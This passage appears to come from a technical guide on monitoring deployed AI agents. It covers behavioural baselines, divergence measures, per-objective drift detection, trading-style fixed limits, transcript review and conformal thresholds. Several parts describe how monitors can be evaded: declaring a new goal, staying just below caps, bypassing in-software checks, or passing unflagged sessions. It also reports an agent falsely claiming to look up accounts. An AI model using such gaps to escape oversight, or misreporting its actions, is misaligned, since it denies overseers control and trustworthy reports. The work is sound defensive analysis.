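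This example also shows that no baseline is enough to catch a fault the agents have always had. In the calmest group, 0.7% of positions ended in liquidation, where the exchange closes a position because its losses have nearly exhausted the money behind it, compared with 4.3% in the most volatile group. Ignoring volatility was dangerous, but it was normal for these agents. Catching such a fault requires a separate judgement about how an agent should behave.

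### Measuring a change in tool mix

Most features in the table are single numbers, but a tool mix is a set of shares that add up to 100%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence summarises the difference between two such sets. For each tool, one divides its share today (*p*) by its share in the baseline (*q*), takes the base-2 logarithm and multiplies the result by today's share. The divergence is the total:

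KL(today, baseline) = sum of *p* × log₂(*p* / *q*)

The divergence, measured in bits, is zero if the two mixes are identical and positive otherwise. It is closely related to the rarity weights in IDES, which used the negative logarithm of an item's past share. The divergence equals the average of these weights over today's calls, minus the average they would have if today's shares were also the baseline.

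Suppose 70% of the customer-service agent's tool calls normally look something up, 25% create or update a ticket and 5% issue a refund. One day the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%.

| Tool | Baseline share | Share that day | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 70% | 60% | −0.133 |
| Ticket | 25% | 20% | −0.064 |
| Refund | 5% | 20% | +0.400 |

The contributions add up to about 0.20 bits. Nearly all of the change comes from refunds, whose share quadrupled. Swapping *p* and *q* to measure the baseline relative to the day gives about 0.14 bits instead, so anyone who reports a divergence needs to say which direction they used.

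A more serious problem is that the formula divides by the baseline share. If the agent calls a tool it has never used before, that share is zero and the divergence is infinite, even if the call was harmless and only one of thousands. Adding a small artificial count to every tool avoids this, but then the result depends on the count chosen.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence solves both problems by comparing each mix with the average of the two:

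JS = ½ KL(today, average) + ½ KL(baseline, average)

In the example, the average mix is 65%, 22.5% and 12.5%. The day diverges from this average by 0.032 bits and the baseline by 0.047 bits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of the two, about 0.04 bits. It is the same whether the day is compared with the baseline or the baseline with the day, and it can't exceed 1 bit. The 0.20 and 0.04 figures describe the same day on different scales, so a threshold set for one measure doesn't apply to the other. Whether 0.04 bits is unusual depends on how much ordinary days vary and how many calls each contains.

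Neither measure accounts for what a tool does. Suppose an outage produces a day with 48% lookups, 47% tickets and 5% refunds. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the baseline is also about 0.04 bits, though an increase in tickets costs far less than four times as many refunds. The divergence also barely responds to rare events. If one call in a thousand goes to a tool the agent has never used, such as one that deletes accounts, and the rest of the mix stays the same, the divergence is only 0.0005 bits. The tool mix therefore works best as a general check for unexpected changes, with separate features for costly actions and an immediate alert when an agent first uses a sensitive tool.

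A tool mix leaves out conversations without any tool calls, so these need attention too. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested models as customer-service agents with simulated customers. One model, Muse Glimmer 30B, made no tool call in 45.5% of its 1,452 conversations. In one of them, it repeatedly wrote that it was looking up the customer's account but never did. Another model, Qwen 3.8 27B, made at least one call in every conversation. Counting "no tool used" as a category of conversation would reveal this fault, whereas the shares of calls might look normal. A simple tool mix also leaves out the order of calls, but the same formulas work on the shares of short call sequences like those that Forrest and colleagues recorded.

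### Deciding which agents belong to one type

Agents of one type can share a list of features to measure, and often a baseline. The obvious first way to group them is by purpose. A sales agent and a customer-service agent both chat with customers, but a sales agent's job is to recommend products and close orders. In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a sales agent proposed a concrete next step in 88% of conversations. How often an agent does this is a sensible feature to measure for sales, but of little use for complaint handling.

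An agent's tools and authority determine what it can do and how much harm its mistakes can do. For instance, two customer-service agents may use the same mix of tools, but if one can refund up to £50 and the other up to £5,000, they need separate baselines for refund amounts. More false alarms are acceptable for the second agent because a missed problem could cost a hundred times as much.

Inputs are easy to overlook because they often lie outside the agent's instructions. In Barton and colleagues' newer fleet, the software showed agents short lists of the biggest movers, with three assets in each category. The lists displayed nine of about 100 available assets, and those nine accounted for 46.5% of new positions, about five times the share expected from random selection. Agents chose the asset ranked third for gains 1.75 times as often as the one ranked fourth, which was not on the list.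 Lengthening the list would probably change the agents' positions even if their model, instructions and tools stayed the same. Whoever owns the baseline therefore needs a record of changes to the information that an agent receives.

The model version can matter as much as the job. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) compared two trained versions of a support agent on 500 conversations and found that one gave a text answer in 57.4% of them and the other in 85.4%. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case from the food-delivery service Keeta, where one training method produced a version of the customer-service model that immediately handed customers over to staff and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. More broadly, *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' behavioural profiles shift between model generations.

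Models also differ in which features are stable. Barton and colleagues replayed 280 trading situations three times each and required a trade every time. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of the situations, while two Qwen models did so in about 90–95%. An agent running on either Qwen model varies its choice of asset so much that a single unusual choice is hardly evidence of anything. Order size, which follows the risk setting, is a much better feature to measure for such an agent.

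"Trading agent" can be too broad a type. Naja and colleagues studied four agents that had access to the same assets and trading system but followed different strategies. The agents made 2,627 trades between February and August 2026, 18% of them with real orders. In the table below, the stop is how far an agent plans to let the price move against it before closing the trade.

| Strategy | Trades | Median holding time | Median stop |
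|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 1,507 | 2.9 hours | 0.8% |
| Trend-following | 593 | 5.0 hours | 1.0% |
| Breakout | 349 | 4.3 hours | 1.0% |
| Reversal | 178 | 57.1 hours | 3.9% |

A baseline built from all four agents would mostly describe the momentum agent, which made 57% of the trades, so many of the reversal agent's ordinary trades would look far too long. Worse, the baseline could hide a failure in the momentum agent. If that agent held a position for 50 hours, its exit mechanism might have failed, but the trade could look normal because the reversal agent made plenty of similar ones. The agents' automatic exits did fail for nearly two weeks in August 2026, when a configuration setting disabled them during a system migration.

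Making types too narrow leaves each with too little data. The reversal agent made less than one trade a day. Splitting its 178 trades by three levels of volatility and two market directions would leave an average of about 30 per group, with far fewer in some. The agent also closed no positions in April, so a baseline from that month would contain no completed trades.

Agents can share a baseline for only some features. The momentum, trend-following and breakout agents have similar holding times and stops, so they could probably share a baseline for those features, but not for the number of trades. It is reasonable to group agents by purpose, tools and authority, then check whether their inputs and models produce different behaviour. If two agents in a group have some history, one can build a baseline from the first agent's runs and test it on normal runs of the second. If the false-alarm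 rate is close to the intended rate, the agents can share that baseline. If not, the type can be split according to the features that cause the extra alarms. Passing this test does not show that the shared baseline will catch problems, since a very broad baseline also produces few false alarms.

### One baseline per objective

The same agent may behave differently from one task to the next. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a monitoring framework that keeps a separate baseline for each of an agent's objectives and uses these baselines to detect drift. Many of the paper's examples come from finance.

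Suppose the trading agent sometimes aims to rebalance a portfolio and sometimes to reduce risk. Half its orders are sales when it is rebalancing, and 95% are when it is reducing risk. A single baseline covering both could raise a false alarm on a day spent only on reducing risk. Under the same baseline, heavy selling when the agent was supposed to be rebalancing might pass as ordinary risk reduction. With a baseline for each objective, that selling stands out as a change in behaviour without a change in objective.

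For each objective, MI9 records the frequency of different events, tools and sequences. It compares recent frequencies with the baseline using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For continuous measures, such as response times, it uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks recent and baseline values together and checks whether the recent ones tend to rank higher or lower. Using ranks makes the test suitable for heavy-tailed measures. MI9 repeats these comparisons over a moving window of recent activity and adjusts its thresholds to how much the agent has varied in the past.

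The method depends on knowing the agent's objective. A compromised agent could escape detection if declaring a new goal were enough to change its baseline. MI9 therefore adopts a new baseline only if the declared change is consistent with the agent's behaviour and with outside information, though the paper does not specify how much consistency is enough. The objective on record can also be wrong without any attack. In Barton and colleagues' newer fleet, one agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and still cited that strategy three weeks later. Comparing this agent with a baseline for its current strategy should raise a justified alarm, but a reviewer would need the old instructions to understand it.

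Keeping a separate baseline for each objective also leaves less data for each one. If the trading agent has four objectives that occur equally often, each baseline gets only five decisions a day. When an objective has too little history, MI9 starts with the baseline of a similar objective if there is one. Otherwise it uses "conservative thresholds" and refines them as data accumulate, with general anomaly detection as a fallback. Wang, Singhal and colleagues do not define similarity, give a starting threshold or say how many runs are enough. It is also unclear whether "conservative" means more alarms, to catch more problems, or fewer, to avoid interrupting the agent.

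Some of MI9's example settings for an investment bank work from an agent's first decision because they are fixed rules. A trading agent loses access to tools if it trades an unauthorised instrument, and it goes into isolation if a position exceeds 150% of its limit. The agent also receives closer monitoring if it departs from its strategy by more than two standard deviations, but that rule requires some history. These settings are illustrations and were not derived from data.

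Wang, Singhal and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, 362 of which contained no attack. Language models wrote the scenarios, produced the monitoring logs and calculated the results, and no real agents took part. MI9 detected 99.81% of the violations, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing monitoring tools.

A false-positive rate is usually the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, which is how the false-alarm rate is defined here. MI9's figure in this test is instead the share of detections that were false, or one minus the precision. The paper gives it as 0.0121 and labels it a percentage, but the format suggests that it is a fraction, which would make it 1.21%. If each of the 671 attack scenarios produced one correct detection, about eight false detections would yield that figure. If those eight all occurred in different attack-free scenarios,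 the false-alarm rate would be 8 / 362, or about 2.2%. For the customer-service agent, this would mean about nine false alarms a day, rather than the five expected at a rate of 1.21%.

The figure also depends on how common attacks are, and they made up 65% of the scenarios. If one in 1,000 real conversations involved an attack, the customer-service agent would be attacked once every two or three days. With nine false alarms a day, about 96% of alarms would be false, though the monitor would be no worse at telling attacks from normal activity.

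The paper reports results only for MI9 as a whole, so readers cannot tell how many detections came from the drift component. The scenarios offer little evidence either way, since the largest categories were prompt injection, model inversion and data poisoning, and none was labelled as drift. A fixed rule or permission check could have caught many of these attacks without a baseline. Separate baselines make sense for objectives that produce clearly different behaviour, but this test does not show that they detect more problems or raise fewer false alarms than a single baseline per agent.

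## Covering an agent before it has live history

On their first day, the customer-service agent has dealt with no real customers and the trading agent has placed no real orders. The company can still generate artificial history for them, set fixed limits on what they may do and have someone review what they did. These measures fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use them together.

### Producing data before launch

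The easiest data to get come from test cases. The team writes a few hundred requests, connects the agent to copies of its tools and has it work through each request several times. Many companies already do this to check quality. SecurityBrief Asia describes a Google example in which an agent looks up company filings for analysts. The agent answers multi-turn questions and is graded on task success, tool use and hallucination. It passes one test only if every filing number it cites appears exactly in its tools' output. Logs from such tests record which tools the agent called, how often and with what arguments, so they can also serve as a first baseline.

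Repeating a test case shows how much the agent varies on the same request, but not how it handles other requests, so 200 cases run ten times each are a much narrower sample than 2,000 different conversations. People who write test cases also tend to favour hard or risky ones, which distorts the overall rates. Suppose half the cases concern damaged goods, compared with a tenth of real conversations. At the refund rates used earlier, 55% for damaged goods and 5% for the rest, 30% of the test runs end in a refund. Weighting the two rates by the real mix gives 10%, which is a better starting point. The company can get the real mix from the records of the employees who did the job before.

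Weighting can't correct for artificial conditions. Invented customers tend to write clearly and answer every question, and copies of tools rarely time out. A language model may also recognise an invented scenario and behave differently.

Replay tests the agent on real data from the past, such as last month's customer messages or last year's share prices. Past messages show how customers write and include odd problems that no test writer would think of. But recorded data doesn't change in response to what the agent does. In a recorded conversation, the customer's second message answers what an employee wrote, so if the agent asks a different question, the rest of the record no longer fits. Replay therefore gives good evidence of how the agent handles the first step, but testing later steps requires a simulated customer.

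In a replay, the tools must also return what they would have returned at the time. If the agent looks up a complaint from March in today's database, it will find that someone has already paid the refund and correctly decline to pay another. A replay against current data could therefore make it look as if the agent almost never gives refunds.

Replaying old prices to a trading agent creates further problems. The model may have been trained on later text that reports which shares went up, and the agent's orders cannot move recorded prices. The set-up can also remove the behaviour the team wants to measure. Barton and colleagues' replays, for instance, required a trade every time, which makes them useful for studying what agents choose but not how often they would trade.

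In shadow operation, the agent receives live requests and proposes actions, but the software records the proposals without carrying them out. An employee handles each request as usual. The proposals reflect current customers, products and prices, and reviewers can compare each one with what the employee did. But this method is slow because requests arrive only at their normal rate. After two weeks, the trading agent would have proposed only about a dozen trades.

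Shadow operation stops resembling live use as soon as the agent proposes something with consequences. If the agent proposes a refund but the employee refuses one, the customer replies to the refusal. For a trading agent, the software can simulate filling each order at the current price and track the resulting portfolio, so that later decisions build on earlier ones. But a real order might fill only in part or move the price.

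### How far rehearsals can be trusted

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that established tests of AI agents do not justify broad conclusions about how the agents will behave in the field. They argue that a test supports such conclusions only as far as its system, conditions, sampled cases and measures match real operation. Agents weaken several of these matches at once. For example, an agent in live use may choose sources and tools that it never used in the test. An agent that keeps a memory also changes from week to week even if nobody alters it, so a rehearsal with an empty memory may show only how it behaves in its first few days.

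The review is about military systems. It gives good reasons to expect an agent's behaviour to change between testing and deployment, but it did not measure the change for any agent, so it gives no figure to allow for. Richard and colleagues think narrower claims, such as how much an agent varies from run to run, could still hold up if testing methods mature. This suggests that a rehearsal is a more reliable guide to how much a feature varies on a given kind of request than to its overall rate.

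Each team therefore has to measure the gap for its own agent, and can start by counting flags. Suppose the team sets a threshold that flags 1% of rehearsal runs. On the first live day, it should flag about four of the customer-service agent's 400 conversations, with a standard deviation of about two. If it flags 30, either real conversations differ from the rehearsals or the agent is misbehaving, and someone has to read the 30 to find out which. The trading agent should produce only about one flag a week, so the same check would take a month or more.

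Rerunning the original test cases after launch helps locate the cause when an agent behaves differently than it did in rehearsals. If the results match the earlier ones, the agent has probably not changed, and the difference comes from the customers, the data or the live tools. The difference may affect only some features. For example, the order of tool calls might match the rehearsals while real conversations are twice as long. The team can then keep the rehearsal data for tool order and replace the length data once it has enough live runs. How many it needs depends on the threshold it wants to set.

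### Fixed limits and the trading rules

Owners can set a fixed limit without any data by deciding what the agent is for and how much loss they can bear. Automated trading is a well-developed example because regulators have required such limits there for years.

In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5 (*Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access*, 2010), which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to maintain controls that limit their financial exposure. According to Courthouse News, these controls must block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds. The hypothetical trading agent would probably send its orders through such a broker, but the thresholds protect the broker and could be far higher than any loss the agent's owner would accept.

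The EU's rules for investment firms that trade by algorithm, known as RTS 6, list the controls in more detail (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016*, 2016). ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, applies them as current law in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), and the UK's version, *General organisational requirements*, retains the same list of pre-trade controls. RTS 6 does not mention AI, as the law firm Macfarlanes notes in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*. But ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if a computer algorithm determines an order's timing, price or quantity, even if a trader approves each order, so adding an approval step doesn't take an investment firm's agent outside the rules.

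Before deploying a trading algorithm, a firm must set limits on the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it trades on. The European Commission's preamble calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring at this stage, even for an algorithm that has already run successfully on another venue. After deployment, other controls apply to every order. The table below adapts some of these controls to the two hypothetical agents, using invented amounts.

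| Control in RTS 6 | Trading agent | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order value | 1% of the portfolio per order | £50 per refund |
| Price collar, which blocks orders outside a price range | Within 2% of the last traded price | No refund above the price the customer paid |
| Maximum number of messages to the exchange | 10 orders, changes and cancellations per hour | 20 tool calls per conversation |
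| Throttle on repeated executions, which disables the system until a designated employee re-enables it | 5 trades by the same strategy in a day | 3 refunds to the same customer in a month |
| Permission to trade each instrument | 30 named shares | Orders and refunds, but no payroll or staff records |
| Market and credit risk limits | No new purchases after a 2% loss in a day | £2,000 of refunds per day |

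The agent needs a daily cap as well as a cap on single actions. With only the £50 cap, a faulty agent could pay £50 in each of its 400 conversations and lose £20,000 in a day. The daily cap reduces the maximum loss to £2,000, which still leaves room for a busy day if the agent normally pays 40 refunds averaging £25, or £1,000 in total. Under RTS 6, firms must also consider how long they have traded by algorithm when they set their risk limits, which implies that a beginner should start with lower limits.

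The limits have to operate outside the agent. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an instruction in the agent's prompt only makes a violation less likely, and that an agent able to write code could bypass checks built into its own software. Removing a tool prevents its use, and the software that carries out the agent's tool calls can enforce limits on amounts by refusing any call above the cap.

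RTS 6 also requires a way to cancel all unexecuted orders at once, and alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. Firms need a procedure for orders that their controls have blocked but they still want to place. The risk management function must verify the case and a designated person must authorise it, for that trade only. Customer service needs a similar procedure, because without one an employee who faces a legitimate £60 refund may raise the cap for every conversation.

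### Whether limits can replace a baseline

An agent can change a great deal without crossing a limit, and *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) proves this as a theorem. Suppose a monitor checks each action against fixed rules and outputs 1 if the agent has broken any of them and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that acceptable behaviour includes a property of the whole run, such as making about three quarters of calls to low-risk tools. If two runs use only permitted tools but only one has this property, the monitor outputs 0 for both, so nothing calculated from its output can tell them apart. Better rules do not help if they still judge actions one at a time.

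Fernandez illustrates this with a simulated agent that has six tools and gradually shifts its calls from 75% safe, 20% intermediate and 5% risky to 15%, 75% and 10%. In a run of 300 calls, safe tools received 72% of the first 50 and 26% of the last 50. The rules could not have raised an alarm, and did not, because neither of the two forbidden tools was among the agent's six and the only other rule allowed up to ten levels of delegation while the agent stayed at one. The simulation therefore shows what the theorem means, but not how often real limits miss such changes. Fernandez leaves tests with live language models to future work.

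The theorem also relies on two debatable assumptions. The first is that rules judge each action on its own, which Fernandez believes is true of every practical system. However, RTS 6 requires a throttle that counts repeated executions and price collars that also apply over a period of time. The daily refund cap also depends on earlier actions. The second assumption is that acceptable behaviour includes something that can't be seen in any single action. If "acceptable" meant "breaks no rule", the monitor would identify it perfectly.

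Cumulative limits only partly close the gap. Under the £2,000 cap, the customer-service agent could go from 40 refunds a day to 79, at £25 each, without triggering anything. A baseline would detect this easily, because the refund share would rise from 10% to nearly 20%. Unlike a baseline, though, the cap guarantees that the company would lose at most about £1,000 a day more than usual, and the company could work out that figure before launch.

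Limits are also easy to audit. An auditor can submit an order above the cap in a test system and see whether the software rejects it. In the United States, brokers periodically test their market-access controls, and the chief executive's annual certification is based on these tests, according to *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, which supervises brokers. A statistical baseline would be much harder to certify because its alarms depend on past data and a chosen threshold. Fernandez's detector also needs some history, since it compares an agent with a snapshot of its first 50 steps. Rehearsals could supply that snapshot, but they differ from live use.

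Even mandatory limits are not always good. ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had built the controls into their trading, but ESMA found that practices often differed and were not always robust.

Limits can also miss harmful combinations of permitted steps. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an external email, which may leak data although each step is allowed. They propose software that judges each step in light of the earlier ones. For instance, it could block external emails once the agent has read restricted records. Such a rule also needs no live history, but someone has to think of the combination in advance. Kaptein and colleagues present the idea without experiments.

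On balance, limits protect against large losses better than a baseline does in the first weeks, when the baseline is weakest. Later on they are a poor substitute for a baseline, because an agent whose behaviour has changed won't trigger them if it stays just below the cap.

### Transcript review and Google's two layers

Transcript review can catch some of what limits miss. A person or a language model reads the record of a run and judges it against the agent's instructions. If the agent grants a refund under a policy that does not exist, a reviewer can spot it the first time it happens.

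A person who needs three minutes per conversation would take 20 hours to read each day's 400. If a typical transcript has 5,000 tokens, a language model would process two million tokens a day, which would cost $6 at an assumed price of $3 per million. At the same price, a company with a million conversations a day would pay $15,000 daily, so it has a strong incentive to read only some of them.

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection is a service that selects which agent sessions to review. Google announced it at its Cloud Next conference in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, and offers it as a private preview. A lightweight statistical pass scans all of an agent's activity and flags unusual sessions, which a language model then examines in depth. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* also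 lists a third layer, which analyses individual tool calls when a case needs closer attention.

An example in Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* shows how the layers work together. A user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The calls cause no errors and break no explicit policy. The first layer flags the session because the calls are numerous and repetitive. The language model then reads the exchange and concludes that the user is systematically copying the catalogue. The finding has critical severity and a probability of 95%, and includes recommendations such as limiting how often that user can call the tool.

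The service works on logs, outside the live path, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it also can't stop the first action that looks suspicious. An application can retrieve the findings and block later tool calls. That may save most of the catalogue, but it would be too late for a single large order, which only a limit or an approval step could have prevented.

*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design to look for intruders in computer audit logs. A fast statistical model screens the logs and a team of language-model agents investigates its alerts, for as little as $0.06 a day. Yan and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive to have language models classify the logs directly. But their screening model needs a short period of harmless activity to learn what is normal. Google's service can't enrol an agent that has no logs yet, and the overview specifies no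 minimum history for the statistical layer. A statistical filter is likely to be least reliable just after launch. With 400 conversations a day, it would be cheap enough to skip the filter at first and have a language model read everything.

Problems in sessions that the filter does not select can also go unnoticed. For example, a fraudster might talk the customer-service agent into a £45 refund while the agent makes its usual four tool calls. Nothing about the session is statistically unusual, so the language model may never read it. Reading some transcripts at random provides a little protection, as long as the reader recognises the problem. If 1% of conversations contain a problem, a random sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 100 has a 63% chance.

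This can be hard because a transcript does not contain everything that matters. An employee doing a stocktake might make the same requests as the user in Google's example, and only the company's records would show which of them had a reason to see the whole catalogue. The 95% in that example is the system's own estimate. A company can only learn how often such verdicts are right by testing them on cases with known answers.

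Reading conversations one at a time has the same weakness as limiting actions one at a time. If the agent becomes slightly more generous with doubtful complaints, every refund may seem defensible on its own while the total doubles. To notice this, a reviewer would need to compare the daily refund share with a baseline.

### A plan for the first month

Richard and colleagues argue that some evidence about an agent can only come from real use. They therefore see deployment as a decision that someone has to keep making, with conditions under which old evidence expires and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. In practice, the company can start the agent with little authority and give it more as evidence accumulates. The table shows a possible schedule for the customer-service agent after it completes its tests and replays.

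| Week | What the agent may do | Review | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose actions in all 400 conversations a day, while employees do the work | A language model reads everything, and employees discuss refunds on which they disagree with the agent | The team can explain differences from the rehearsals, and every fixed limit has blocked a deliberate test |
| 2 | Handle 40 conversations a day, with an employee approving each refund | A language model reads everything | Employees reject few refunds, and none of the rejected ones points to a serious fault |
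| 3 | Handle 200 conversations a day and pay refunds of up to £20 without approval | A language model reads everything, and a person reads 20 transcripts a day at random | The baseline flags about as many live runs as intended, and someone has explained each flag |
| 4 | Handle all conversations and pay refunds of up to £50, within the daily cap of £2,000 | The same, with a person also reading every refund above £20 | Reviewers find no new kind of fault, after which the language model can read flagged runs and a random sample |

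The approval step in the second week would involve only about four refunds a day. Kaptein and colleagues warn that approval does not scale, because a reviewer given too many requests and too much context may approve them without checking. They also note that the steps before the request may already contain a violation, so the employee should see the whole conversation.

The team should record what the agent proposes as well as what it completes. If employees reject a third of its refunds, a baseline built from completed refunds partly reflects the employees' judgement. Limits also distort the record. In the third week, the agent pays no refund above £20 on its own, so its unsupervised payments can't show what is normal between £20 and £50. Each extension of authority permits actions that have no live history, which is a reason to extend one kind of authority at a time where possible and to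 review everything above the old limit at first.

A monthly schedule does not suit the trading agent, which makes only 400 decisions and perhaps two dozen trades in 20 trading days. If it spent the first week in shadow operation and then placed small real orders, it would finish the month with about 18 real trades, possibly all in a calm market. The company could cap these orders at 0.1% of the portfolio and have a person approve each one. The agent would place only about one order a day, so the person would have time to check each one properly, and there is little reason to end approval after a month. The company should raise the cap only once the agent has traded acceptably in both calm and volatile markets.

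Changes to the agent can undo this progress. ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It suggests firms consider new tests after retraining a model, replacing a data feed or changing a risk threshold. Raising the trading agent's order cap changes a risk threshold, so the team should rehearse the agent under the higher cap before applying that cap to real orders.

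## Setting a threshold from few runs

Once an agent has completed some runs, in rehearsal or live use, its owner can choose the score above which a run raises an alarm. With only a few dozen or a few hundred runs, it is hard to know what false-alarm rate a given threshold will produce. A common rule of thumb for this can be badly wrong. Ranking the runs works better, but it needs more runs than some agents will ever produce.

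### Why three standard deviations is a poor threshold

The rule of thumb is to flag any value more than three standard deviations above the average. In a normal distribution, 0.135% of values exceed that threshold, or about one conversation every two days for the customer-service agent. But durations, amounts and counts are usually skewed. If conversation lengths followed an exponential distribution, in which short values are common and long ones increasingly rare, 1.8% would exceed the threshold, or about seven a day.

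A small sample causes errors even if the values are normally distributed, because the average and standard deviation are estimates. With ten runs, the rule flags about 0.9% of new normal runs on average, seven times the intended share.

A threshold set three standard deviations above the average can also miss extreme values. Suppose ten conversations last 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 10 minutes. Their average is 5 minutes, their standard deviation is 2.4 and the threshold is about 12 minutes. If the longest had lasted an hour, the threshold would have been 63 minutes, and the hour-long conversation would have passed as normal. An even longer conversation would also have passed, because no value in a sample of *n* can be more than (*n* − 1)/√*n* standard deviations above the sample's average, and for ten values that limit is 2.85.

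### Ranking runs instead

Ranks avoid the problem of skew because they don't depend on the shape of the distribution. The team scores *n* calibration runs, which are runs it believes to be normal and has set aside for this purpose. It then calculates a conformal p-value for each new run:

p = (1 + number of calibration runs that score at least as high as the new run) / (*n* + 1)

If there are 99 calibration runs and four of them score at least as high as the new run, the p-value is 5/100, or 5%. A small p-value means few normal runs looked this unusual.

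The method assumes that the *n* calibration runs and a new normal run are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. The new run then has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of scoring highest. If the alarm goes off only when a run outscores all the calibration runs, a 1% false-alarm rate requires 99 of them. With 49, the smallest possible p-value is 2%, so an alarm set at 1% would never go off.

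Calibration requires runs that weren't used to build the baseline. A baseline fits the runs it was built from better than it fits new ones, so their scores are too low, and a threshold based on them would produce too many false alarms. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) therefore build the scoring method on one part of the data and calibrate it on the rest. If the trading agent's baseline uses 200 decisions and its threshold another 99, the team needs 299 in total.

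Each run should also contribute only one score. If the team scores all five tool calls in a typical conversation separately and allows 1% false alarms per call, nearly 5% of conversations could raise a false alarm. Ranking conversations by their highest-scoring call avoids this problem. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) takes the same approach with robots and notes that whole runs can be exchangeable even if the steps within them are not.

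If the team compares each run only with others of the same kind, it needs enough calibration runs of each kind. *GridAnchor* (2026), which checks what AI agents claim about an energy system, calibrates six classes of claim separately. If the customer-service agent has 40 conversations a day about damaged goods, collecting 99 of them takes two and a half days, compared with six hours for 99 conversations of any kind.

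Ties, where many runs get the same score, can make an alarm useless. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested a warning system for language-model agents with a false-alarm budget of 10%, and in 25 of 48 trials it raised no alerts. The system sorted an agent's progress into a small number of risk states, and successful calibration runs reached the riskiest state so often that flagging it would have exceeded the budget. The system worked much better on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, where one configuration detected 83.7% of failures with 8.8% false alarms. Counting the customer records opened per conversation could cause the same problem. If 3% of normal conversations open two records and none open more, any threshold will flag either none of the normal conversations or at least 3% of them, so the team can't set a 1% false-alarm rate.

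*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that faulty calibration runs usually make the alarm too lenient. If five of the 99 runs were faulty and have the five highest scores, a new run must score higher than all five to raise an alarm. Someone should therefore read the highest-scoring calibration runs, but not remove every one that looks odd. Some normal runs look odd too, and leaving them out would make the threshold too low.

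### From an average to a guarantee

The 1% rate holds only on average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. Suppose the threshold is the highest of 99 scores. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 1% if all 99 runs scored below the level that 1% of normal runs exceed. Each run has a 0.99 probability of doing so, so the chance that all of them do is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. The same calculation gives a 14% chance that the true rate is above 2%, which for the customer-service agent would mean more than eight false alarms a day instead of four. This error doesn't average out over time, because the team uses the same threshold every day.

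More calibration runs reduce the uncertainty, but slowly at low rates. Bates and colleagues show that the relative spread of the true rate is roughly 1/√(*nα*), where *α* is the intended rate and *n* is the number of runs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes 1,000 calibration runs as sufficient for most purposes. That is reasonable for a 10% error rate, where the spread is about a tenth of the rate. At 1% the spread is about a third of the rate, and at 0.1% the relative spread is about the same as with 99 runs at 1%.

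To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *α*, the team needs enough runs, *n*, that (1 − *α*)ⁿ is at most 0.05. The highest score from those runs is then called a tolerance limit. The table shows how many runs this requires and how long they take to collect if the customer-service agent's conversations are spread evenly over the day.

| False-alarm rate | Runs for the rate to hold on average | Runs for 95% confidence | Customer-service agent | Trading agent | Agent that runs monthly |
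|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 3.5 hours | 3 trading days | 5 years |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 18 hours | 15 trading days | 25 years |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 7.5 days | 150 trading days | 250 years |

The last three columns give the time needed for 95% confidence, counting every run. Features that exist only in some runs take longer. The trading agent makes just over one trade a day, so it would need most of a year to produce 299 order sizes.

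Nuclear engineers use the same numbers to decide how many times to run a reactor simulation. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, show how far the guarantee raises the limit above the true percentile. For normally distributed values, the limit from 59 runs averaged 41% above the true 95th percentile, and the limit from 299 runs averaged 24% above the true 99th. For the customer-service agent, a threshold set at the highest of 299 scores would flag 1 in 300 normal conversations on average, or 1.3 a day, though the team could have tolerated four. The higher threshold also misses problems that would have been caught by a threshold that flags 1% of normal conversations.

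With more runs, the team can set the threshold at a lower-ranked score and keep the same 95% confidence. In Hallee and Metzroth's comparison, the second-highest of 473 scores overshot by 17% and the fourth-highest of 773 by 12%. The customer-service agent produces 773 conversations in two days, so its owner has little reason to stop at 299. The same improvement takes the trading agent nearly eight weeks.

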